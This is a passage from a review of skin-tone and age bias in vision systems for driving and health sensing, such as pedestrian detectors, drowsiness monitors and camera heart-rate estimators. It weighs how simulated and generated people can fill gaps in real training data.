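| All eight | 23.7% | 43.9% | 30.1% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed significantly more children than adults. On average, the detectors missed light-skinned and dark-skinned people at nearly equal rates, but this average combines opposite results. The four general detectors missed more light-skinned people, and the difference was significant for three of them. Most of the specialised detectors missed slightly more dark-skinned people, but those differences could be due to chance.

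The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points. King's College London publicised that gap in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, instead found that detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 0.44 points. The gap between children and adults remained at about 20 points.

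Pedestrian detectors miss more children than adults, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because children look smaller in pictures. A simulator could test this by placing children closer to the camera than adults, so that both appear the same height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a child 1.2 metres tall at 10 metres and an adult 1.8 metres tall at 15 metres both appear 120 pixels high. If the detector still missed more children, size in the picture couldn't be the whole explanation.

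An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), did find a skin-tone gap. It tested eight detectors on 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned pedestrians. When a detector's box had to overlap the labeled box by 75 percent, average precision was 67.1 percent for light skin and 55.9 percent for dark skin. At 50 percent overlap, it was 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around dark-skinned people. Li and colleagues required only 50 percent overlap, so their overall result is compatible with this one. A loose box is less dangerous than a missed person, though it could make a car misjudge the person's position.

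The gap at 75 percent remained when Benjamin Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people, which suggests that differences in how often people were hidden don't explain it. They also warn that with a sample of 100 dark-skinned people, a precision estimate could be off by up to 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned pedestrians.

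The evidence on skin tone is weakest for night, when a gap seems most plausible. Benjamin Wilson and colleagues had data on 15 dark-skinned pedestrians at night, and Li and colleagues had about 119, judging by their published miss rates. On average, the detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed 47.2 percent of light-skinned people at night and 44.0 percent of dark-skinned people, a difference that was not statistically significant. At night they missed women more often than men by 3.4 percentage points, compared with almost no gap by day.

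Newer work covers more pedestrians but doesn't have more skin-tone labels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 people in European cities. The detectors missed people more often when they were seen from the side or standing with their legs together. If one demographic group appears in those poses more often, an audit could mistake the effect of pose for an effect of skin tone or age. Side views also matter because they often show people crossing the road.

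The same study shows how much an audit's results depend on the minimum confidence required for a detection to count. Raising the minimum from zero to 0.75 increased the share of people missed from 7.2 to 60.6 percent for the specialised detector ALFNet, and from 1.2 to 10.8 percent for Cascade R-CNN. An audit should therefore use the same minimum that the car would use.

*InsightBoard* (2026), a tool for monitoring subgroup errors during training, used one of the photograph collections from the two skin-tone audits. Its pilot data had 847 people labelled as dark-skinned and 6,614 with unknown skin tone. Simulated pedestrians could fill the gap in night-time data, but checking the result would still require photographs of enough real pedestrians.

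### Drowsiness detectors on unfamiliar drivers

The 2019 audit of drowsiness detectors shows how hard it can be to explain a failure without matched pictures. In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke trained models on three public datasets. The models were 85.3 to 98.7 percent accurate on pictures held back from those datasets. The researchers then tested them on 30,348 pictures from online videos of South Africans with skin tones from light to dark. The accuracy of models trained on two of the datasets, NTHU-drowsy and DROZY, fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between "awake" and "drowsy".

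The researchers see this as a sign of possible racial bias, but it may have more to do with how small the datasets were. NTHU-drowsy had 18 people for training and DROZY had 14. With so few faces and rooms, a model can memorise them and then fail on anyone filmed elsewhere. The paper doesn't give separate accuracies for light-skinned and dark-skinned South Africans, so these models may have failed equally on both groups.

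The third dataset, CEW, provides stronger evidence of a skin-tone effect. It has about 2,423 people, including a few with dark skin, and models trained on it lost only a little accuracy on the South African pictures. When the researchers arranged the test faces by similarity and marked the errors, many were among the darkest faces. This is a useful warning, but the arrangement reflects every similarity between pictures, including background and lighting.

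Few later studies could answer the question. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, found that most studies used people of one ethnicity and many didn't report ethnicity at all. Privacy is part of the problem. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* notes that some datasets haven't been published, to protect the people whose faces they show.

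A simulator could test whether skin pigment or memorised surroundings explain the errors, without using anyone's face. The team would render the same open and closed eyes with six skin tones in one cabin, then with one skin tone in six unfamiliar cabins. A drop in accuracy across skin tones would point to pigment, and a drop across cabins would point to memorised surroundings. The team could then label the South African videos by skin tone and check whether the errors on real faces follow the same pattern.

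## Training on simulated people and testing on real ones

If a system fails on some group, developers can render simulated people from that group and add the images to the training data. To find out whether this helps, researchers have to train the system with and without the simulated people, test both versions on real people, and report the error for each group. Few studies do all of this. The studies that come closest deal with remote heart-rate sensing, where there is a physical reason to expect larger errors for people with dark skin.

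### How melanin weakens the pulse

Each heartbeat briefly increases the amount of blood in the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin darkens by an amount too small to see but large enough for a camera to record. McDuff, Hernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Non-Contact Vital Sign Measurement using Synthetic Avatars*, model this at each pixel. In simplified form,

pixel value = light × (surface shine + light returned from inside the skin) + camera noise

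The pulse signal is mostly in the light returned from inside the skin, which crosses the pigmented outer layer twice. If that layer lets through 90 percent of green light in a light-skinned person and 50 percent in a dark-skinned person, then 81 percent and 25 percent gets through both crossings, so the signal is about a third as strong in the dark-skinned person. With the same camera noise, a program would have to average about ten times as many pixels to get an equally clear signal, because averaging reduces random noise only by the square root of the number of pixels.

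Evidence from worn sensors is mixed. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) cites several studies that found larger heart-rate errors in darker skin, but also a test of six commercial wearables that found no significant effect. Cameras may have more trouble with dark skin than wristbands do, because a camera usually depends on the light in the room, while a wristband shines its own light into the skin.

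Results from real videos support that. Comas, Alomar and colleagues (2024), in *PhysFlow*, trained three networks on one collection of face videos, UCLA-rPPG, and tested them on another, MMPD. They also tested POS, a fixed formula for combining the colour channels. The table gives the average error in beats per minute by Fitzpatrick type:

| Method | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 5.76 | 9.06 | 12.78 | 11.17 |
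| PhysNet | 3.90 | 7.69 | 10.65 | 13.74 |
| EfficientPhys | 4.18 | 7.42 | 11.92 | 16.25 |
| DPMN+TDM | 3.09 | 4.98 | 7.77 | 11.08 |

POS has no training data, so unbalanced training can't explain why its error roughly doubled between types III and VI. The networks' errors rose by a factor of 3.5 to 3.9, which suggests that a shortage of dark-skinned people in their training data widened the gap. Better training data might remove this extra error, but it can't restore the light that melanin absorbs.

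Using a different sensor can avoid part of the problem. *CardiacMamba* (2026) uses EquiPleth, a set of video and radar recordings of 28 light-skinned, 49 medium-skinned and 14 dark-skinned people. With CHROM, another fixed colour formula, the average errors for light and dark skin differed by 4.97 beats per minute. Combining the camera with radar, which detects movement instead of colour, reduced the difference to 0.26. As with the miss ratio for SynthFaces, a small difference alone doesn't prove that a method is accurate.

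Many collections of real videos lack the skin-type labels needed to show whether a gap exists. *SAMA* (2026) tested a heart-rate method on five public collections, but the versions it used had skin-type labels for only two people in total. Computing ITA from the videos didn't help, because PURE's recordings of light-skinned participants were so dimly exposed that their median ITA was −46°, which is in the range for dark skin.

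### Avatars with a pulse

In the 2020 study, McDuff and colleagues rendered 50 avatars with an early version of the approach Wood and colleagues later used for their face simulator. They used recordings of real pulses to vary the colour of the avatars' skin and the way it scattered light. Twenty-four avatars had skin of type I or II, 16 had type III or IV, and 10 had type V or VI. Each appeared in nine 10-second videos.

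The real training videos came from AFRL, a collection of 25 people with similar skin tones. The test used MMSE-HR, a separate collection of real people. The table gives the average error in beats per minute, with the number of people in each group:

| Training videos | II (8) | III (11) | IV (18) | V (2) | VI (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 5.79 | 3.12 | 2.84 | 11.4 | 7.42 |
| Avatars only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 3.47 | 13.9 | 31.8 |
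| Both | 2.10 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 5.43 | 1.88 |

Adding avatars to the real videos reduced the error in every group, and by more than half for types II, V and VI. This is encouraging, but types V and VI had only two people each, so one badly filmed person could skew the average.

Training on avatars alone gave an error of 31.8 for type VI, even though a tenth of the avatars had type VI skin. An error that large makes the estimates useless, since a true pulse of 70 would typically be estimated at about 38 or 102. Including a group in a simulated dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work for real people in that group.

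In *Synthetic Data for Multi-Parameter Camera-Based Physiological Sensing*, McDuff, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained on 1,000 avatars and no real videos. The error fell as the number of avatars rose from 25 to 600, then levelled off. They suspected that the additional avatars looked too much like existing ones to add new information.

They also sorted the avatars' skin textures from light to dark and trained one model on lighter avatars and another on darker ones, expecting each to do best on people with similar skin. But on real people with skin types II to V in MMSE-HR, the model trained on darker avatars did at least as well as the other in every group. The paper shows the errors by group only in a chart and doesn't give the number of people in each group. The 2020 counts for the same collection suggest that type V had two people. The comparison leaves out type VI, the group on which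 the earlier avatar-only model failed badly.

McDuff and colleagues suggest that darker avatars make the task harder, which forces the model to learn better. A model trained only on strong pulses may miss faint ones, but learning to find faint pulses should also let it find strong ones. This works only if the pulse is fainter in the darker avatars. The simulator takes skin colour from scans and has no separate melanin layer, and the paper describes no check that the rendered pulse weakens as it would in real dark skin.

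The darker avatars may also have resembled the test group more closely. Nearly half the avatars in the 2020 study had type I or II skin. If the 1,000 new ones had a similar mix and the team split them evenly by skin tone, the lighter half would have contained almost only types I and II, while the darker half would have covered types III to VI. By the 2020 counts, 31 of the 39 test participants had type III, IV or V skin. The closer resemblance wouldn't explain why the model also did well on type II.

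The result may also be due to chance, since the paper describes only one model trained on each set of avatars. A better test would be to render the same avatars with light and dark skin, train several models on each version, and test them on many more real people with type V or VI skin.

### SCAMPS

McDuff, Wander and colleagues (2022) released a public dataset of avatars called *SCAMPS*. It has 2,800 videos of 20 seconds each, with skin textures drawn from 511 face scans. To make a video, the program

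1. picks a heart rate between 40 and 150 beats per minute and varies the time between beats slightly;
2. turns the beats into a pulse wave, in which a smaller second wave follows each main one;
3. uses this wave to change the colour beneath the skin's surface and the distance light spreads there, with the strongest effect in green;
4. adds breathing, blinking, hair, clothes and surroundings, and renders the result.

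The head turns in 2,000 of the videos, the face changes expression in 1,400, and the light and background move in 400. Because the program generates the pulse, it can supply the exact timing of every beat.

The pulse changes all the skin on the face in the same way. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely to be ideal and that the dataset doesn't represent skin types equally.

The researchers trained a network called DeepPhys on the simulated people in SCAMPS and tested it on real people. Its average heart rate error was 5.42 beats per minute on UBFC-rPPG, a collection of 42 people, and 4.59 on MMSE-HR. CHROM, a method that requires no training, had lower errors of 3.10 and 3.74. The researchers also used a third collection, made up of real videos, to choose which stage of DeepPhys's training to keep. The results do not show errors separately for each skin type.

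Newer networks have had very different results with SCAMPS. In *ToTMNet* (2026), a network trained on SCAMPS had an error of 1.58 on UBFC-rPPG, while EfficientPhys had an error of 35.3 after training on the same data. *Efficient and Robust Multidimensional Attention in Remote Physiological Sensing* (2025) found that training on SCAMPS made existing models much worse on real videos but hardly affected the paper's own model. The choice of network therefore seems to matter a great deal when the training data are simulated.

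Even an average error of 1.58 beats per minute is weak evidence that a model works for dark skin. Only about 5 percent of the people in UBFC-rPPG, or about two of the 42, are dark-skinned. If the error were 20 for those two and 0.66 for everyone else, the average would still be 1.58.

### Turning light skin dark

Researchers can also darken the skin in videos of real people, keeping the movement, lighting and heartbeat from the original recording. Ba, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with the UBFC-rPPG dataset in *Overcoming Difficulty in Obtaining Dark-Skinned Subjects for Remote-PPG by Synthetic Augmentation*, using 32 people for training.

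An existing program could already change the apparent race of a face, but it processed each frame separately and lost the faint colour changes caused by the pulse. Ba and colleagues used its output as a guide to appearance and trained their own video generator to meet two goals. Each frame had to match the guide to within 0.1 in pixel value, which left room for the colour changes, and a second network, a heart-rate estimator called PhysResNet, had to recover the original pulse from the finished video. The researchers alternated between improving the generator and training PhysResNet on both real and converted videos.

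They tested the estimator on 58 people from another collection, VITAL. The table gives the average error in beats per minute:

| Training videos | Types I–II (21 people) | Types III–IV (25) | Types V–VI (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 3.38 | 4.67 | 6.92 |
| Converted only | 4.36 | 4.52 | 5.61 |
| Both | 2.37 | 2.95 | 4.97 |

Ba and colleagues report that their method cut the error for dark-skinned people by about 31 percent. That figure compares PhysResNet trained on real and converted videos with a different network that had an error of 7.19 when trained on real videos. Adding converted videos to the training data reduced PhysResNet's own error by 28 percent and the other network's by 18 percent.

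PhysResNet's error also fell by 30 percent for types I and II and by 37 percent for types III and IV. Its error was about twice as high for dark skin as for light skin both before and after. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more varied training videos in general, and the study did not compare this method with another way of adding variety.

The results for converted videos alone are better evidence that skin tone mattered. Replacing the real videos with darkened copies lowered the error for dark skin and raised it for light skin. McDuff and colleagues had expected this pattern from their light and dark avatars but didn't find it. Flaws in the conversion could explain the higher error for light skin, but not the lower error for dark skin.

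However, melanin should weaken the pulse, so the generator shouldn't preserve it exactly. If it gives dark skin the pulse of light skin, the estimator trains on too few faint signals. Conversion is much faster, though, taking about 0.005 seconds per frame, compared with 20 seconds for the 2020 avatars.

PhysFlow replaces the race-changing program with direct settings for skin lightness and hue. Comas and colleagues used it to add darker versions of the UCLA-rPPG videos during training. On real people with type VI skin in MMPD, the error fell from 13.74 to 9.47 beats per minute with PhysNet, from 16.25 to 10.53 with EfficientPhys and from 11.08 to 8.72 with DPMN+TDM. The errors for type V also fell, by 1.0 to 4.2 beats per minute.

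These are useful gains, but the errors for type VI were still 2.4 to 2.8 times the same networks' original errors for type III. Comas and colleagues don't report how the added videos affected types III and IV, so the remaining gap is uncertain. Their main paper also doesn't give the number of people in each group.

*A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) took another approach, pooling real datasets to estimate breathing rate. For skin type VI, training on the combined datasets gave an average error of 2.91 and did better than training on a single one. The result is tentative because few participants had very light or very dark skin.

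### Avatars whose pulse is too easy to read

*Heartian* (Fan, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026) builds avatars from videos of real people and gives them a pulse. Each avatar is made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, and the user can change its lighting. The program creates the pulse by varying the green part of the skin's albedo in time with a heartbeat that the user chooses.

Fan and colleagues ran existing heart-rate programs on the finished avatars, including ones made from all 33 people in MMPD. The table compares POS's average error on these avatars with its error on the real videos that Comas and colleagues tested:

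| | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 5.76 | 9.06 | 12.78 | 11.17 |
| Avatars | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.80 | 0.47 |

Two other programs also had their lowest errors on type VI avatars, at 0.10 beats per minute each. The two studies processed the videos differently, so their absolute errors aren't directly comparable, but the order of the groups can be compared. Type VI was among the hardest for POS in real videos and the easiest in avatars.

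Fan and colleagues present this as evidence that the pulse survives across skin tones, but it is a reason for caution when using the avatars for training. The program learns how strong to make the pulse in each recording, and nothing in its formula weakens the pulse for skin with more melanin. A model trained on such avatars might learn to expect a clear signal from dark skin. Fan and colleagues propose using the avatars as training data but did not test this.

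### Skin built in layers

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a simulator that models pigment directly. Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2024) describe it in *S-SYNTH*. It produces close-up pictures of skin lesions, and each patch of skin has three main layers:

- The epidermis, 0.02 to 0.15 millimetres thick, contains melanosomes, the tiny packets that hold melanin.
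- The dermis, 1 to 4 millimetres thick, contains a network of blood vessels.
- The hypodermis contains fat.

The user can set the melanosome fraction, which is the share of the epidermis that melanosomes fill, and the blood fraction. The program works out how strongly each layer absorbs and scatters light of different wavelengths, then traces light through the skin. A simplified formula that ignores scattering and other absorbers shows why the melanosome fraction matters so much:

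share of light that survives one crossing = e^(−f × k × d)

Here f is the melanosome fraction, k is how strongly pure melanosomes absorb the light, and d is the thickness of the epidermis. If k is 50 per millimetre and d is 0.06 millimetres, 94 percent of the light passes through the epidermis once when f is 2 percent, but only 55 percent does when f is 20 percent. After two crossings, 89 and 30 percent of the light remains.

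Such layers could also make heart-rate avatars more realistic. If the program slightly raised the blood fraction with each beat, the melanin above the blood would automatically weaken the visible pulse in darker skin.

In S-SYNTH, a lesion starts as a single cell and spreads at random, mostly inwards. Some cells can start extra bursts of growth, which give the lesion an irregular outline. The program then adds hair and recorded lighting and renders the picture in about three minutes. It also supplies the exact outline of the lesion.

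Andrea Kim and colleagues rendered 10,000 images with random settings and used them to train a program that marks which pixels belong to a lesion. They scored it by the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + true area)

If the predicted and true lesions each cover 1,000 pixels and share 800, the score is 0.8.

The real images came from two public collections: ISIC, with 1,815 training images, and HAM10000, with 7,200. (The paper reverses these two numbers, but its totals for the collections match the order given here.) The researchers trained on parts of each collection, with and without simulated images, and tested on 520 and 1,015 other real images.

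Adding simulated images to each partial set of real ones raised the score. With the full sets, it still helped on ISIC but made little difference on the larger HAM10000. Replacing some of the real images with simulated ones kept the score close to that of the full real set, but training on simulated images alone lowered it. Simulated skin images therefore look useful as a supplement for teams with few real ones.

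The scores for darker skin also improved. This result matters most here, but it appears only in supplementary charts, and the evidence for it is weak. So few real images showed dark skin that the researchers merged the darkest class with the next one, "tan1". They sorted the images by ITA, so some of the "dark" images may show lighter skin in poor light. They also trained only one model for each mix of data, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

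S-SYNTH did better as a test. The researchers rendered another 19,965 images in which they varied one property at a time, including 9,075 with different melanosome fractions. Programs trained on real images scored lower as the melanosome fraction rose, just as they scored lower on darker skin in real images. Scores were lower overall on simulated images, so a team couldn't use those scores to predict the error on patients, but the simulator reproduced the direction of the skin-tone gap.

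Irregular lesions and more blood in the skin also lowered the scores, while hair had a small effect. However, S-SYNTH doesn't model any specific disease, so it can help test whether a program finds the edge of a lesion on dark skin, but not whether it can tell a melanoma from a harmless mole.

### Rendering faces before real training

Face recognition provided some of the earlier evidence that simulated people can supplement real ones. In their 2018 study, Kortylewski and colleagues first trained a network on a million rendered faces and then on about 455,000 photographs of 10,575 people. They tested whether it could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The table gives accuracy for the first two real test sets and, for the third, the share of true matches accepted when the system wrongly accepted 10 percent of false ones:

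| Training | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered faces only | 88.9% | 80.1% | 62.5% |
| Photographs only | 91.2% | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Rendered faces, then photographs | 95.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Rendered faces, then a quarter of the photographs | 91.7% | 93.8% | 85.6% |

Rendered faces were a poor replacement for photographs, but training on them first let the team use only a quarter of the photographs with little loss of accuracy. The exact gains are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 93.3, 95.8 and 90.6 percent for what appears to be the same combination as in the third row.

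When Kortylewski and colleagues turned the rendered heads no more than 35 degrees to either side, instead of 90, the gains disappeared and the IJB-A result fell to 82.7 percent, below the result from training on photographs alone. A narrow range of skin tones might do similar harm, but they didn't test this or report results for any demographic group. Their face model, built from 200 scans, was also poorly suited to adding dark skin.

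### New faces on one pedestrian

Rendered pedestrians can also be given new faces with little effort. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained StyleGAN2 on 24,000 flattened pictures of facial skin and wrapped the new skins it produced around the head of an existing 3D pedestrian. They changed only the face, not the clothing or body. They could adjust attributes such as age, gender and beards, but they don't list skin tone among the controls. Only 35 of the 24,000 training pictures showed people in their seventies.

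Researchers trained a pedestrian detector, YOLOv7, on 6,000 real street images with and without 6,000 simulated ones. Adding the simulated images raised average precision on real test images from 88.0 to 91.7 percent for the KITTI dataset and from 67.3 to 70.0 percent for BDD100K. When they instead replaced half of the KITTI images with simulated ones, keeping the total at 6,000, average precision on KITTI fell to 45.1 percent.

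It is doubtful that the new faces caused the gains. A pedestrian 120 pixels tall has a head only about 15 pixels high. The simulated images also added new streets, vehicles and positions. Bhowmick and colleagues don't compare their images with otherwise identical ones in which every pedestrian has the same face.

Adding simulated data made a second detector worse. It used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its precision fell from 48.0 to 45.2 percent on KITTI and from 34.4 to 27.5 percent on another collection, A2D2. A new facial texture doesn't change a pedestrian's shape, so it adds nothing useful to a lidar scan.

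The same limit applies to children, whom the pedestrian detectors in the earlier audit missed most often. Putting a child's face on an adult's body doesn't produce a child-sized pedestrian. Bhowmick and colleagues don't break down errors by age or skin tone, so their results can't show whether the new faces made the detector safer for any particular group.

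## The trade-off between control and realism in safety uses

A picture can look real to a person (visual realism) and still lack what a safety system needs from it (task realism). A generated video of a face may have convincing pores and eyelashes, but if the skin doesn't change colour with each heartbeat, the video is useless for training a heart-rate sensor. A plastic-looking avatar could still work well if light passes through its melanin and blood as it would in real skin.

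More visual realism doesn't always help, even when the task is simply to find people. In *RealDriveSim*, Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their new simulated street scenes with older sets, including pictures captured from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which they consider clearly less realistic. They trained the same network on each set and scored how well the pixels it labelled as people matched the true ones in real street pictures. On mostly German streets, the network scored 62.3 after training on the game and 53.1 after training on RealDriveSim. On American streets, it scored 54.2 after training on the game and 27.1 after training on RealDriveSim.

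Jadon and colleagues attribute the game's good overall results on American streets to its American setting, but the setting can't explain why the game also did better on people in Germany. The number and variety of pedestrians may have mattered more than how realistic they looked.

### Three sources compared

For the team with the driver monitor, the options compare roughly as follows:

| | Photographs | Generator images | Simulator renders |
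|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Limited to people and conditions the team can find | Through wording, which may change other attributes too | Each setting separately, within the available scans and artwork |
| Labels | Human judgement, or a sensor worn during filming | The prompt, which the picture may not match | Exact for shape and position, but only as good as the model for skin and pulse |
| Variety | Real, but usually few people | Many people, some of them near-duplicates | Many combinations of a limited set of parts |
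| Domain gap | Smallest, if the camera and setting match | Often hard to see, so easy to miss | Often visible |
| Cost | High for each new person | A few cents per picture | A few cents per picture, after the scans and artwork |

Labels for generator images can be wrong in ways that a viewer won't notice. For example, when a generator changes a person's pose or lighting, it may also turn the person into someone else, which is a serious labelling error in a dataset meant to teach face recognition. *DigiFace-1M* (2022), a collection of 1.2 million rendered faces, avoids this error because a simulator can keep the same head and skin when the pose or lighting changes.

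### Real data, augmentation and better rendering

Adding real pictures is the most dependable way to narrow the domain gap. Jadon and colleagues trained a detector on four synthetic sets, then trained it further on real street pictures. The table gives its average precision for people on the mostly German streets:

| Synthetic set | Synthetic pictures only | After training on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
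| VIPER | 27.7 | 66.3 |
| SHIFT | 39.8 | 66.3 |
| RealDriveSim | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Synscapes | 61.6 | 68.6 |

Adding real pictures reduced the difference between the best and worst sets from 34 points to about 2. The comparison has no score for real pictures alone, so it can't show how much the synthetic ones contributed. Jadon and colleagues did report a real-only score for lidar. Adding RealDriveSim to the real scans raised the score for people from 63.4 to 69.6 on one collection and from 55.6 to 66.7 on another.

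Adding real photographs to a balanced simulated set can unbalance it. Suppose a team renders 10,000 drivers, a sixth of them in the darkest of six skin-tone classes, and adds 10,000 photographs in which 2 percent of drivers are in that class. The class's share then falls from 16.7 percent to 9.3 percent. If the team trains on the photographs last, the class makes up only 2 percent of the final stage. Repeating the photographs of these drivers can restore the class's share, but it doesn't add any new people to the data.

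Image augmentation greatly reduced the facial-landmark errors described earlier, but it can destroy the signal in other tasks. Suppose each heartbeat changes skin brightness by 0.5 percent. Randomly brightening or darkening every frame by up to 10 percent would hide the pulse signal, while applying one change to the whole video would preserve the signal's relative size. The team should also keep the simulator's own skin setting as the label, since ITA changes with brightness.

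Better rendering keeps the labels and the control, but a team can tune it too closely to one place. Synscapes imitates the German street pictures, and a network trained on it scored 51.7 overall at labelling them, compared with 47.4 for a network trained on RealDriveSim. On American streets, the RealDriveSim network did better, scoring 38.7 to the Synscapes network's 35.4. Schneider and colleagues' measurements of MetaHuman renders show that finer detail doesn't guarantee the right colour either.

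Developers can use a generator to make new skins for a simulator. *Bringing Diversity from Diffusion Models to Semantic-Guided Face Asset Generation* (2025) describes a program that turns generated portraits into skin textures for 3D heads. To remove the portraits' lighting, the program makes the textures resemble those of 200 scanned people, which can make skin tones less accurate for people whose appearance is rare among the scans. A small set of scans can thus remove some of the variety in a large set of portraits. The developers therefore supplied a separate skin colour, estimated from flat areas they picked by hand.

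### Passing renders through a generator

A team can also render a person and have a generator make the picture look more like a photograph. The usual method adds some noise to the render and lets the generator remove it. A little noise barely changes the picture, but with a lot, the person's pose, shape and skin may no longer match the simulator's labels.

Cuevas-Velasquez, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human Understanding with Controllable Synthesis*, tested this on BEDLAM, the synthetic dataset of bodies. As the pictures became more realistic, they matched the true body shapes less closely, and networks trained on them became less accurate. The researchers reduced the mismatch by giving the generator the depth, surface directions, edges and joint positions from the simulation. They also kept the noise at 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, for faces, hair and clothes. They used 0.5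 for feet, because lower levels didn't turn bare feet into shoes.

With these limits, the new pictures improved one network's accuracy on three collections of real images by 2 to 5 percent. Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues still advise caution about pursuing realism, partly because many body-pose programs work on small crops, where fine detail may not matter.

The prompts stated each person's race and gender to keep the skin consistent with the render. This replaces a known skin colour with a social category. If a generator draws nearly all Black people with very dark skin, as Stable Diffusion XL did in an earlier audit, it could darken a driver who had medium-brown skin in the simulator.

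Other programs learn to translate renders into photographs by making the translated renders hard to tell apart from real photographs. This can remove anything that is rarer in the photographs than in the renders. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) describes a program that was trained to match scans without tumours and removed the tumours from its input.

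Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with people in *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They inserted virtual pedestrians into real street pictures and trained one network to make them look real, while another, called a discriminator, was trained to distinguish the altered pictures from untouched ones. The discriminator could identify the altered pictures by their extra pedestrians, so the first network learned to erase those pedestrians.

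The researchers fixed this by using one discriminator for pedestrians and another for everything else. Adding the resulting pictures to the training data raised a network's average precision for outlining people from 33.0 to 35.6 percent.

Skin tone could still change under this arrangement. Suppose 50 of 100 virtual pedestrians have dark skin, but only 10 percent of the real ones do. The program could match the real mix by lightening 40 of the 50 dark-skinned pedestrians. The pedestrian discriminator wouldn't prevent this, because it compares all virtual pedestrians with all real ones. If it compared pedestrians only within the same skin class, lightening their skin would no longer improve the match, but the team would need reliable skin labels for the real pictures.

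### How much does skin change?

Evidence that image-altering programs lighten skin goes back at least to *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), which tested a Snapchat face lens on six faces of people who weren't white. The lens lightened five of them by one shade.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. They had three openly available editors apply 20 instructions to each of 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age. The instructions included showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned skin. Across the 5,040 results, two vision-language models judged the skin to be lighter in 72 to 75 percent of edits for Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people.

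The size of the shift is less certain. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, the models gave the three editors average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 edits. Human raters gave the same edits average scores of 3.18 to 3.22, which is about a third as much lightening. They still found significant differences between racial groups.

Describing the person's skin, hair and features in the prompt reduced unwanted changes of race in one editor, most of all for Black people. But the reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven racial groups, which is more than the scale allows. The editor's average score was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. Lu also doubts that text prompts alone can remove a generator's skin-tone bias.

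In *Rendering-Refined Stable Diffusion for Privacy Compliant Synthetic Data*, Patwari, Schneider and colleagues (2024) replaced people in photographs with rendered bodies in the same pose, then used Stable Diffusion XL to make the bodies look like real people. Raters gave the faces more than 4.5 out of 5 for matching the requested ethnicity. However, the generator often produced nearly identical images when two prompts named similar skin tones, so a set of images meant to cover 10 skin tones evenly could show only a few.

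In the same experiment, the results depended on the task. An object detector trained on pictures with replaced people did slightly better on real pictures than one trained on the originals, with an average precision of 26.4 percent compared with 25.3 percent, although most of the 75,000 training pictures probably had no replaced people. In judging age, the larger of two classifiers was right 48.2 percent of the time after training on generated people and 58.4 percent after training on real ones.

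Face recognition gives a more favourable result. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, compiled the accuracy of models trained on DigiFace-1M and on Digi2Real, which uses a generator to make those rendered faces more realistic. The table gives the results on real photographs by the test's four racial groups:

| Training pictures | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
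|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiFace-1M renders | 65.6% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| Digi2Real | 80.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| Real photographs (CASIA-WebFace) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% |

Accuracy rose for every group, and the gap between Caucasian and African faces narrowed from 7.0 to 4.7 points. The error for African faces was still about 1.3 times the error for Caucasian ones, as before. These gains don't show that the generator preserved skin tone. If it lightened a person equally in every picture, a model could still learn to recognise that person, whereas a heart-rate sensor or skin classifier would be trained on the wrong skin tone.

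The gain also depends on the method. In *Synthetic to Authentic* (2024), the better of two programs for making renders more realistic raised the share of true matches accepted from 56.4 to 61.7 percent, with the system set to accept 0.1 percent of false matches. Results with the original renders varied by about 5 points between runs. Real photographs gave 98.1 percent.

None of these experiments compared the skin in each class of render before and after a generator altered it. This would be easy to test because the simulator can identify which pixels are skin. The team could run 100 renders from each skin class through the generator and record the average change in lightness, hue and ITA. The test should include several light sources, since Zeng and Kalantari found that a program can make pale skin look dark by adding shade.

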